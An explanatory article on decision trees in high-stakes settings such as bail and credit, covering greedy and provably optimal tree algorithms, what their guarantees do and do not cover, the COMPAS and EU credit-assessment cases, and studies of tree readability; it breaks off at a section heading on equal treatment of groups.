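# Decision trees as audit tools and transparent baselines for high-stakes AI decisions

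## Decision trees, opaque systems and audits

A decision tree is a model that reaches a result through a sequence of questions about a case, where each answer determines the next question. Courts and lenders use computer systems to help decide whom to release before trial and who gets credit, and outsiders often cannot follow how these systems reach their results. An institution can replace such a system with a decision tree small enough to read. A researcher can compare a tree of this kind with the system on the same cases, or build one that imitates the system or shows where it goes wrong. An audit is an examination of a decision system to find out how it behaves, whom it harms or whether it follows a rule.

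### A small loan tree

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The first question is whether the applicant has missed a payment on any debt in the past year. If not, the tree predicts repayment. If so, the second question is whether the applicant earns more than €3,000 a month. The tree predicts repayment for those who do and default for the rest.

Suppose an applicant missed a credit card payment in the spring, earns €3,400 a month and started her current job four months ago. The missed payment leads to the question about income, and her answer leads to a prediction that she will repay. Her new job doesn't affect the prediction because no question in the tree concerns employment. She can also work out that the tree would have predicted default if she earned €2,900 a month.

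Each question is called a split because it divides the cases that reach it into groups. Each end point is called a leaf and gives a prediction. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf. The loan tree has two splits, three leaves and a depth of two. Every leaf is one if-then rule, and Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) point out in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* that a complete tree of yes-or-no questions with depth *h* has 2^*h* such rules. At depth ten that is 1,024, which is more than most people could hold in mind. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a highly branched tree can be too much for a person to take in, even though every part of it is open to inspection.

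An algorithm normally chooses the questions, using records of past cases. A lender with records of 1,000 finished loans might give the algorithm 800 as training data and reserve the other 200 as held-out data. Accuracy is the share of cases for which the prediction is right. Accuracy on the training data can be misleading, because a tree with enough leaves can reproduce nearly all of the 800 results, including those due to chance, and still do badly on new applicants. The held-out loans give a fairer estimate, as long as future applicants resemble past ones.

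### How an algorithm grows a greedy tree

The two best-known algorithms for learning trees are CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993. Both remain in frequent use, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). They build greedy trees from the top down, choosing the split that looks best at each step and never revising it. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm starts with all the training cases in one group and finds the feature and threshold that best divide it. It repeats the search within each new group, stopping when a group contains only one kind of result or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group is a leaf, which predicts the most common result among its cases.

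"Best" here means the new groups are as unmixed as possible. CART typically measures how mixed a group is with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group with result *i*. With two possible results, it runs from 0, when all cases have the same result, to 0.5, when the group is evenly divided.

Wilhelm and Zweig work through the arithmetic for an imaginary bank with ten customers, six elves and four ogres, which gives credit only to elves who earn more than 10 coins. Three of the ten qualify, so the impurity at the start is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. A split on salary produces five high earners, three of whom get credit (impurity 0.48), and five low earners, none of whom do (impurity 0). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.24. A split on species produces six elves, half of whom get credit (0.5), and four ogres, none of whom do (0), for an average of 0.30. The algorithm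 therefore splits on salary first, and a split on species then separates the high earners perfectly. A tree that split on species first would give every customer the same answer, and a modest difference in the mix of customers can determine which tree the algorithm builds.

C4.5 works in much the same way. However, it scores splits by the information gain ratio and can divide a category such as occupation into more than two branches at once (*ACT*, 2025).

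The greedy method is fast, but it passes over questions that are uninformative alone and decisive in combination with another, because they score poorly at the top of the tree. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer note in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) that after one bad split near the top, the algorithm may make many more splits to compensate. Van der Linden and colleagues add that a greedy tree can, in theory, be arbitrarily larger than the best one. An optimal tree comes with a proof that no other tree of the allowed kind scores better on the training data. Such trees take much more computation, and Hu and colleagues were the first to publish sparse ones for data on criminal defendants scored by COMPAS.

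### High-stakes decisions

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously affect someone's liberty, health, livelihood or rights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives advertising as an example of a low-stakes setting, where people have little need to understand the model.

In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on, for example, civil rights or access to credit. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that determinations about bail, sentencing, parole and re-offending fall into this category. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that help law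 enforcement authorities assess the risk of re-offending. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for *Annex III* systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Secrecy and complexity: COMPAS and credit scores

Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, is an example of the complicated kind. Anyone can read each tree, but following all of them together is much harder. The standard example of the proprietary kind is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe developed for US correctional agencies.

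COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin describes its output as three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The scores are based on a comparison with similar people, so they do not give the likelihood that one individual will re-offend. Loomis scored high on all three, and the trial judge mentioned the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the formula without seeing it. The court replied that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as the number of earlier arrests. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not as the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. It also required a written warning that Northpointe does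 not disclose how the factors are weighed because it considers this a trade secret.

Outsiders know the general form of the formula but not its weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, explain that Northpointe collects 137 variables, condenses them into subscales such as history of violence, and adds up some of these together with the defendant's age and age at first arrest. The researchers looked for people in Broward County, Florida, who appeared to have the least risky record possible for their age. If the documentation were correct, these people's scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. The line was bent, which suggests that the public description is wrong, but only Northpointe could confirm this. In the ABA Journal's *Risk-assessment algorithms challenged in bail, sentencing and parole decisions*, Northpointe's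 director of consulting, Angel Ilarraza, says that there is "no secret sauce" and that people simply do not understand the method well.

Outsiders have measured how well the scores work despite the secrecy. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County and matched them with later criminal records. They treated any score above four as a prediction of recidivism. The prediction was right for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or about 65 percent. Among defendants who did not re-offend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had scored above four, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe disputes the analysis. The records also show new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes, so any tree that learns from these records will learn to predict arrests.

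Credit scores raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found his credit standing insufficient. The court ruled that people in this position have a right to learn which of their personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which the loan applicant could read off her tree. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

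An auditor often has no access to the formula. For such cases, the OMB memorandum tells agencies to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Each input an auditor submits this way is a query.

### Three trees for one lender

The purpose of a tree depends on what it learns to predict. Suppose the lender already has an opaque system for approving loans, and for a trial period it lent to everyone regardless of the system's decision. The table gives the usual result for each group of applicants.

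| Applicants | What happened | System's decision | Was the system right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, a year or more in the job | Repaid | Approve | Yes |
| No missed payment, less than a year in the job | Repaid | Refuse | No |
| Missed payment, income above €3,000 | Repaid | Refuse | No |
| Missed payment, income of €3,000 or less | Defaulted | Refuse | Yes |

The loan tree described earlier, with its questions about missed payments and income, learns from the "what happened" column, so it predicts real outcomes. The lender could replace the opaque system with it, or an auditor could use it as a baseline tree and compare its accuracy with the system's on the same held-out loans. If the small tree does as well, the lender has to justify using an opaque system. Rudin and colleagues argue that simple models often do as well on data of this kind.

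A surrogate tree is trained to imitate the system's decisions. Here it would first refuse everyone with a missed payment. Of the remaining applicants, it would approve those with at least a year in their job and refuse the rest, without using income.

A tree trained on the last column predicts where the system errs. It needs all three questions and four leaves. The errors occur among people with clean records and new jobs, and among people with a missed payment and a good income.

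The three trees predict different things about the applicant with the missed payment, the €3,400 income and the new job. The baseline tree predicts that she will repay, the surrogate predicts that the system will refuse her, and the error tree predicts that the system is wrong about her. A reader who mistook the surrogate for a description of borrowers would conclude that people in new jobs are bad risks, although in the table, people in new jobs with clean records repay. If the reader instead took the baseline for a description of the system, they would expect the system to approve her, although it refuses everyone with a missed payment.

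The trees also need different data. A surrogate can be built from the system's answers to queries alone, but the other two trees require real outcomes, and a lender does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The trial period in the example hides this difficulty, which is serious in practice.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers attach several easily confused guarantees to trees. Optimality means that no other tree of the allowed kind scores better on the training data. A constraint is a condition that the finished tree must satisfy, such as a maximum depth or a rule that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate gives the same answer as the system it imitates. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still give wrong answers, as it does for two of the four groups above. A statistical certificate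 uses a sample to set an upper limit on an error rate for a stated mix of cases, with a stated probability that the limit holds.

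## What a provably optimal tree guarantees

Optimality always refers to a particular score. Hu and colleagues use one that combines a tree's errors with its size. For a tree *d* with *H* leaves, the score, or objective, is

*R*(*d*) = ℓ(*d*) + λ*H*

Here ℓ(*d*) is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, and λ is the leaf penalty. A lower score is better. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least one error per hundred training cases to be worth adding. Researchers call the proof that a tree is optimal a certificate of optimality.

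Some algorithms instead set a maximum depth and minimise errors within it, which makes the search faster. However, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, point out that this can produce needlessly complicated trees, because these algorithms don't favour smaller trees within the limit.

### A case where the greedy method fails

Suppose a dataset describes 100 people by three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. The outcome is 1 exactly when A and B differ. The outcome doesn't depend on C, but C happens to match it for 15 of the 25 people in each row of the table.

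| A | B | Outcome | People | With C = 1 | With C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

A greedy algorithm starts by comparing the three features. A split on A produces two groups of 50, each evenly divided between the two outcomes, so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5. A split on B does no better. A split on C produces one group where 30 of 50 people have outcome 1 and another where 20 of 50 do, which lowers the impurity to 0.48. The algorithm therefore chooses C, which predicts the outcome correctly for 60 of the 100 people. Splitting either new group on A or B leaves the same 60–40 mix on both sides, so no further split seems to help and the algorithm stops.

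If it kept splitting anyway, it would reach 100 percent accuracy at depth three, with eight leaves. The tree that splits on A and then on B needs only four leaves. With λ = 0.01, the scores are as follows.

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1 | 50 | 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42 |
| C, then A, then B | 8 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.08 = 0.08 |
| A, then B | 4 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.04 = 0.04 |

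A similar difference in size appears on Monk 2, an artificial dataset that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. Rudin and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves and an optimal one with nine.

### The size of the search

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree of limited size is NP-hard. This means no known algorithm is fast on every dataset, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

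Hu and colleagues count the possible trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 20 trees of depth one. A tree of depth two can split each of the two resulting groups on any of the other 19 features or leave one of them whole, which brings the total to 8,000. There are about 941 million trees of depth three or less, and about 9.2 × 10^28 of depth four or less. Checking all of these at a billion per second would take almost three trillion years.

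### Branch and bound, step by step

An algorithm can prove that a tree is the best without checking every alternative if it can rule out large groups of trees at once. The standard method is branch and bound, which Hu and colleagues used in OSDT (Optimal Sparse Decision Trees). The method is easiest to follow using the example of the 100 people above.

The algorithm keeps track of the best score so far. Suppose it starts with the greedy tree, which scores 0.42. It then builds partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others can still be split. Further splits cannot remove errors in the final leaves, and they add leaves. The errors in a partial tree's final leaves plus the penalty for all its current leaves are therefore a lower bound, so no tree grown from it can score better.

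One partial tree splits on C and makes the leaf for C = 1 final. That leaf contains 20 errors, so the lower bound is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. This is below 0.42, so the algorithm has to keep the partial tree for now. Later it finds the tree on A and B, which scores 0.04. No tree grown from the partial tree can beat that score, so the algorithm prunes the partial tree, which means discarding it and all its descendants.

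Any tree with four or more leaves has a penalty of at least 0.04, so it cannot beat the current best. Trees with three or fewer leaves make at least 25 errors. Once the algorithm has no partial trees left to examine, it has proved that the tree on A and B is optimal.

OSDT also uses a one-step lookahead. Growing a partial tree adds at least one leaf, so the algorithm can add another λ to the lower bound before comparing it with the current best.

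The equivalent-points bound applies to people who have identical features but different outcomes. Every tree gives these people the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least the smaller group. If B had not been recorded, each of the four combinations of A and C would contain 25 people, 15 with one outcome and 10 with the other. Any tree would then make at least 40 errors, and the algorithm could establish this before building one. The bound also shows an auditor how much of the error comes from the available features and would remain with any model that uses only those features.

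Hu and colleagues measured the effect of each of these bounds by removing them one at a time, using the Broward County records with λ = 0.005.

| Version of OSDT | Running time | Trees evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| All bounds | 14.7 seconds | 232,402 |
| Without looking one step ahead | Almost 9 hours | About 285 million |
| Without the equivalent-points bound | Ran out of memory after about 3.5 hours | More than 77 million |

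With all bounds in place, OSDT found the optimal tree after about one second and spent the rest of the time proving that nothing better existed, which is typical of the method. A user who needs only a good tree can often stop early. The gap between the best score so far and the lower bound is then the most that any unexplored tree could improve on it. If the best tree scores 0.36 and the lower bound for all unexplored trees is 0.34, no other tree can be better by more than 0.02.

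### Solving each group only once

OSDT searches through whole trees, which repeats a lot of work. Asking about A and then B splits people into the same four groups as asking about B and then A. The best way to divide one group also doesn't depend on how the others are divided. An algorithm can therefore solve each group separately, store the answer and reuse it wherever the same group appears. This method is called dynamic programming, and the DL8 algorithm applied it to decision trees in 2007.

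*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) combined it with branch and bound in an algorithm called GOSDT. GOSDT identifies a group by the people in it, whereas DL8.5, a faster successor to DL8, identifies a group by the questions that lead to it. If "under 21" and "no earlier job" pick out the same 40 people, GOSDT solves the problem for that group once and DL8.5 solves it twice.

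Each group has its own upper and lower bounds. The upper bound starts as the score for making the group a leaf. Splitting the group creates at least two leaves, so the lower bound starts at 2λ, or at the upper bound if that is smaller. The algorithm tightens both bounds as it works. It can rule out a split on one feature when the lower bounds of the two resulting groups add up to more than the upper bounds for a split on another feature.

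Chaouki, Read and Bifet (2025), in *Branches*, use the same kind of reasoning to decide which part of the search to explore next. Their bound assumes that one more split could separate a group perfectly. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) explains that stopping is therefore optimal when a group's errors, as a share of all the data, are no larger than the penalty for one split, so the algorithm can close that branch. With a penalty of 0.01 and 100 people in the data, the algorithm can stop splitting any group with a single error.

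### The optimal tree for the COMPAS data

Hu and colleagues' experiments use a Broward County dataset of 7,215 people to predict who will be arrested within two years. At λ = 0.005, the optimal tree uses four features and classifies 66.9 percent of the people correctly. This is accuracy on the training data, so it is not directly comparable with the 65 percent that ProPublica measured for the COMPAS scores.

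The proofs behind the algorithm also impose conditions on every optimal tree for these data, and the conditions are easy to translate into numbers of people:

- Every leaf must be right about at least 37 people (0.005 × 7,215 = 36.1). Otherwise, the tree could merge the leaf with its neighbour, keep the neighbour's prediction and save more in penalties than it lost in accuracy.
- Every group that the tree splits must contain at least 73 people (2 × 36.1 = 72.2). A leaf predicts the more common outcome, so it is right about at least half of its cases, and splitting it can correct the other half at most.
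- The tree can have no more than 100 leaves. A tree with one leaf is wrong about less than half of the people, and 100 additional leaves would cost 0.5 in penalties, which is more than even perfect accuracy would save.

These conditions depend only on λ and the number of cases. Anyone given a supposedly optimal tree can check them with a calculator, but a tree that meets them all may still not be optimal.

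### From general solvers to SPLIT

Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal Classification Trees*, wrote the search for a tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. This let them use general-purpose software to search for the tree. They describe the method as practical for datasets with thousands of cases, but van der Linden and colleagues note that on larger problems the software often ran out of time before proving that its tree was optimal.

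An algorithm called BinOCT was faster because it considered only complete trees, in which every path has the same length. There is one such shape with eight leaves, compared with 429 shapes if paths may differ in length. On Monk 1, a relative of Monk 2, BinOCT's best tree was 91 percent accurate and contained two useless splits, while OSDT found one that was 100 percent accurate. Both programs solved the problem they were given, but BinOCT's restriction excluded the better tree. Hu and colleagues then changed BinOCT to penalise leaves too. The modified program had not finished after an hour on a problem that took OSDT 3.4 seconds.

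GOSDT followed in 2020 and can also optimise scores other than accuracy, such as balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight even when one is rare. In the same year, *MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and Hebrard, 2020) presented a dynamic programming algorithm that handled tens of thousands of cases. By the time of van der Linden and colleagues' experiments, the STreeD algorithm could find optimal trees of depth four for 100,000 cases with about 250 yes-or-no features, or for a million cases with about 150. Finding optimal trees deeper than five is still difficult.

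McTavish and colleagues speed up the search by several orders of magnitude using guesses from a reference model, in their case a large collection of boosted trees. The algorithm considers only thresholds that the reference model uses, and it limits the depth of the tree. It also assumes that no small tree will outperform the reference model on a group of cases, so it stops working on a group once it has matched that performance.

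Limiting the search to thresholds used by the reference model weakens the certificate, which now guarantees a result only relative to that model. Suppose the reference model misclassifies 30 percent of the training cases, and the smallest single tree with the same predictions has 12 leaves. At λ = 0.005, the best tree on the reduced set of thresholds scores no worse than 0.30 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.36. If that best tree has eight leaves, its training error is at most 32 percent. A better tree may exist that uses a threshold not found in the reference model.

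BRANCHES, an algorithm by Chaouki and colleagues, keeps the full guarantee: if it finishes, it proves that its tree is optimal. It also accepts features with more than two values. If it runs out of time, it still returns a tree, and in their experiments these trees were better than those from competing methods. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), interrupting a dynamic programming search typically leaves an incomplete or lopsided tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

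Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, gave up the full certificate in exchange for speed. They noticed that the choices close to the leaves of nearly optimal trees tend to be greedy, and that greedy choices do the most damage near the top. Their algorithm, SPLIT, tries every combination of questions down to a chosen "lookahead" depth and fills in the rest of the tree greedily. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones.

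On the 100 people in the earlier example, a lookahead of one question is enough to find the optimal tree. SPLIT tries A at the top, and the greedy method then picks B in both groups. A lookahead of one would fail if the outcome depended in the same way on three features, with a misleading fourth feature in the role of C and a maximum depth of three. After a question about one of the three, the other two would again be useless on their own, so the greedy method would choose the misleading feature.

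In Babbar and colleagues' experiments with trees of depth five and a lookahead of two, SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than other methods for finding optimal trees. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with negligible loss in performance. They also prove that SPLIT never scores worse on the training data than a fully greedy tree under the same limits, and that for some data it is almost perfect while the greedy tree does barely better than chance. However, running SPLIT on a new dataset does not show how far the tree is from the optimum.

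### How much accuracy optimal trees gain

Bertsimas and Dunn tested their optimal trees on 53 datasets and found them 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART on held-out data. Other researchers disagreed, and some found that CART did better. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed these comparisons and traced most of the conflict to whether both algorithms had the same depth limit. Optimal trees usually do better when the limit is the same, but the studies that favoured CART typically let it grow much larger trees. One let CART reach a depth of 30 and compared it with optimal trees that averaged fewer than four leaves.

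Van der Linden and colleagues then ran the largest comparison so far, on 109 datasets with up to 100,000 cases each. With equal depth limits, optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees on held-out data, by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. The differences are much bigger on some datasets, and Babbar and colleagues cite gaps of up to 10 points in experiments by Demirović and colleagues.

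An average gain of under two points is modest, and the difference in size probably matters more to anyone who wants a readable tree. On a dataset about electricity prices, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred when both were trained on 10,000 cases. Greedy trees are sometimes optimal or close to it, as Hu and colleagues found on several datasets, but only a method with a certificate can show this.

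More data does not eliminate the difference between greedy and optimal trees. Van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data from known trees of depth three. With more than 1,000 cases, the optimal method reached 100 percent accuracy with the correct eight leaves. CART, which is greedy, needed 11 leaves to do the same, and under a depth limit it levelled off at 98 percent. With more cases, a greedy algorithm can estimate the value of each split more precisely, but it still chooses the same split at each step.

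They also tested a common objection, that searching through so many trees will find one that fits the training data by chance. This happens when data are scarce and nobody tunes the size of the tree. After tuning, optimal trees were more robust to noise than greedy ones.

In another experiment, an algorithm searched for trees with the lowest overall Gini impurity, instead of using impurity only to pick the next split. The resulting trees were significantly less accurate on held-out data than trees optimised directly for accuracy. Impurity is useful for choosing splits one at a time, but not for optimising the whole tree at once.

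### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate of optimality applies only to one dataset, one set of permitted questions and one value of λ. Even for those, many other trees may score almost as well.

The permitted questions depend on how someone prepared the data. Most of these algorithms need yes-or-no features, so a number such as income has to be converted into yes-or-no questions about thresholds. Van der Linden and colleagues used ten quantiles, which divide the cases into groups of about equal size. If the nearest thresholds for the lender's data were €2,800 and €3,200, the loan tree's question about €3,000 would not be available, and the algorithm would certify the best tree among those that don't use it.

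Lin and colleagues prove that binning can lower the best tree's accuracy even when it removes a threshold only if the cases on either side have the same outcome. They constructed a dataset with two features on which the best tree is 93.5 percent accurate without binning and 92.2 percent accurate with it. Three programs confirmed these figures, and each tree was optimal for the version of the data that the program received. The practical effect may often be small, since van der Linden and colleagues tried several ways of binning and found no significant impact on their comparison. Newer algorithms such as Quant-BnB and ConTree search the original numbers directly, but this is slower, and Quant-BnB works only for trees of depth three or less.

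Which tree is optimal depends on λ as well as the data. In the example with 100 people, the tree on A and B is optimal as long as λ is below one sixth. Above that, the optimal tree has a single leaf and is right half the time, and its certificate is just as valid. In the COMPAS data, a leaf must classify at least 37 people correctly at λ = 0.005, so a group of 30 can't have its own leaf even if all 30 have the same outcome. At λ = 0.001, the minimum is eight. An auditor concerned with a small minority should therefore ask who chose λ and why. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the tree by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. This favours the size that works best on average, and a small group has little effect on that average.

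The certificate also does not cover people outside the training data. Hu and colleagues found that, among trees of the same size, better training accuracy usually led to better accuracy on held-out cases, but not always. They refer to a result from statistical learning theory called the Occam's razor bound, which limits how far the two can differ. In its simplest form, it applies to a list of *M* possible trees that is fixed before anyone looks at the data. If *N* training cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree on the list satisfies

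error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

Suppose the list contains every tree of depth four or less on 20 features. There are about 9.2 × 10^28 ways to arrange the questions and at most 2^16 ways to assign predictions to the leaves, so *M* is at most about 6 × 10^33 and its logarithm is about 77.8. With 7,215 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √((77.8 + 3.0) / 14,430), about 7.5 percentage points. If a tree from this list misclassifies 33.1 percent of the training cases, as the COMPAS tree does, we can be 95 percent confident that it would misclassify at most 40.6 percent of new ones. The margin for trees of depth two would be 3.2 points, which is one reason to prefer small trees.

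The margin is the same for every tree on the list, including greedy ones, so the optimal tree, which makes the fewest training errors, also has the lowest limit on errors in new cases. Held-out data usually give a tighter bound. With 1,443 held-out cases, a fifth of the COMPAS data, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of 3.2 points for a tree of any size. Neither margin applies if the population changes, for example because a court starts using the tree in another county.

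Finally, a tree is certified as optimal for the recorded outcomes, even if some of them are wrong. When Van der Linden and colleagues changed some outcomes at random, optimal trees remained more accurate than greedy ones, but errors in real records are often not random. Suppose 100 people live in each of two neighbourhoods and 60 in each re-offend, but the police arrest 54 of them in the first neighbourhood and 36 in the second. If neighbourhood is the only feature and λ is 0.005, the optimal tree predicts an arrest for everyone in the first neighbourhood and for nobody in the second. Its score is 0.42, compared with 0.455 for the best single-leaf tree. As a prediction of actual re-offending, the optimal tree is correct for 100 of the 200 people, whereas predicting that everyone will re-offend would be correct for 120.

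## What constraints on a tree guarantee

A constraint is stricter than a penalty. Under the leaf penalty λ, a tree with nine leaves can still be chosen if the ninth corrects enough errors, but a limit of eight leaves rules it out. A constraint removes trees from the search, so it never improves the best score on the training data and often worsens it. But any tree the program returns satisfies the constraint, even if the program ran out of time before proving the tree optimal.

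### Size and readability

The most common constraint is a limit on depth or on the number of leaves. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) builds a depth limit into the problem given to a mixed-integer solver. The method starts from the empty layout of a complete tree, which at depth two has three places for questions and four more below them. The solver puts a question or a prediction in each place, or leaves it empty if the path has already ended, so no solution can be deeper than the layout.

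A depth limit guarantees a small tree, and people usually take small size as a sign of readability. Jo and colleagues propose comparing the size of different kinds of model by their "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. For a tree, they count all questions and leaves, so a full tree of depth two scores 7 and one of depth three scores 15. On the COMPAS data, CART trees without a depth limit average 779, a random forest scores 59,126, and a logistic regression scores 6. The regression is therefore slightly simpler than the depth-two tree by this count, although the researchers judge the tree easier for a person to work through.

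In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Rok Piltaver and colleagues collected answers from 69 people to a survey of 98 questions about trees. The most important factor in how well people understood a tree was the depth of the deepest leaf they had to reach to answer a question, which mattered more than the number of leaves.

In the user study for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants used a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network to help them make decisions. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and easier to interpret than the network, and they finished faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had had to use it.

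*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people on Mechanical Turk tried to predict an AI agent's actions using a tree, a program or a written description. Overall, they predicted more accurately with trees than with text, but participants with little computer science experience did significantly better with one of the written versions than with the tree.

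Trees also seem hard to remember. In an experiment for *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), participants sorted records into categories using patterns from a decision tree. Their accuracy was good while they could see the patterns but fell sharply when they had to rely on memory. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the researchers' own alternative.

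Lay people disagreed about trees in the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users. One participant considered the tree the most logical form of explanation, but several others struggled with one that had only two features and two layers. Someone suggested highlighting the path for the case in question. Studies that recruit experienced readers can miss such problems. For example, the instructions for the user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) assume some familiarity with decision trees, which a defendant or loan applicant may not have. Limiting a tree's size probably helps most readers, but these experiments don't establish a depth at which everyone can follow it.

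### Conditions that a path does not need

Someone who receives a decision may see only one path of the tree, and even that path can be longer than necessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if some of its conditions alone guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

Consider a bank that approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (B), or both a permanent job (A) and savings (C). The smallest tree for the rule "B, or both A and C" has these four paths:

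| Path | Decision | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | Approve | B = 1 |
| B = 0, A = 0 | Refuse | B = 0, A = 0 |
| B = 0, A = 1, C = 0 | Refuse | B = 0, C = 0 |
| B = 0, A = 1, C = 1 | Approve | A = 1, C = 1 |

No tree for this rule can be smaller, because the decision depends on all three features and so needs at least three splits, which give four leaves. Swapping A and C would just put an unnecessary test of C on the path B = 0, C = 1, A = 0.

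An applicant with a permanent job but no guarantor and no savings follows the third path. The bank refuses everyone who has neither a guarantor nor savings, so her job did not count against her. She may think it did if the bank gives her the whole path as the reason for its refusal. Her job does matter if she asks what she could change, because with a permanent job, savings alone would get her the loan.

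Izza and colleagues leave the tree as it is and shorten the explanation. Their algorithm provisionally drops each condition on a path in turn and follows the tree again, taking every branch at questions about dropped features. It restores the condition if any branch reaches a leaf with a different prediction, and otherwise leaves it out. For the refused applicant, the algorithm removes A because dropping it leads only to refusals, and keeps B and C because dropping either can lead to an approval.

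The algorithm's running time for one path grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. In the experiments, it processed a whole tree in well under a second on average. Every condition in the shortened explanation is needed, but another selection of conditions from the same path may be even shorter. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard.

Redundant paths are common. Izza and colleagues ran two tree-learning programs on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, which aims to produce readable trees, and 46.9 percent with ITI. Optimal trees can also have redundant paths. In an optimal sparse tree for the COMPAS data, three of the five paths are redundant. In another, for tic-tac-toe positions, one path has five conditions, but two are enough to determine the prediction. A published tree for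 predicting recidivism includes a path for defendants aged 25 or younger with two earlier crimes and no juvenile crimes, but the prediction would be the same with a juvenile record.

Better optimisation can't solve this in general. Suppose a hospital flags any patient who has at least one of ten symptoms. Every tree that exactly follows this rule has a path with ten conditions, where the first nine symptoms it checks are absent and the last is present, even though the last symptom alone is enough to flag the patient. Izza and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of features, and they conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. This conclusion seems too strong for trees in general, since their own algorithm can shorten the explanations with very little computation.

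The drawback of shortening rules is that they can then overlap. Every applicant follows exactly one path of a tree, but someone with a guarantor, a job and savings satisfies both of the bank's shortened rules for approval. If an auditor turns the tree into a list of shortened rules, whole rules can also become unnecessary. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes how to remove these one by one and points out that the order of removal affects which rules remain. Two auditors could therefore produce different lists that describe exactly the same decisions.

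### Equal treatment of groups

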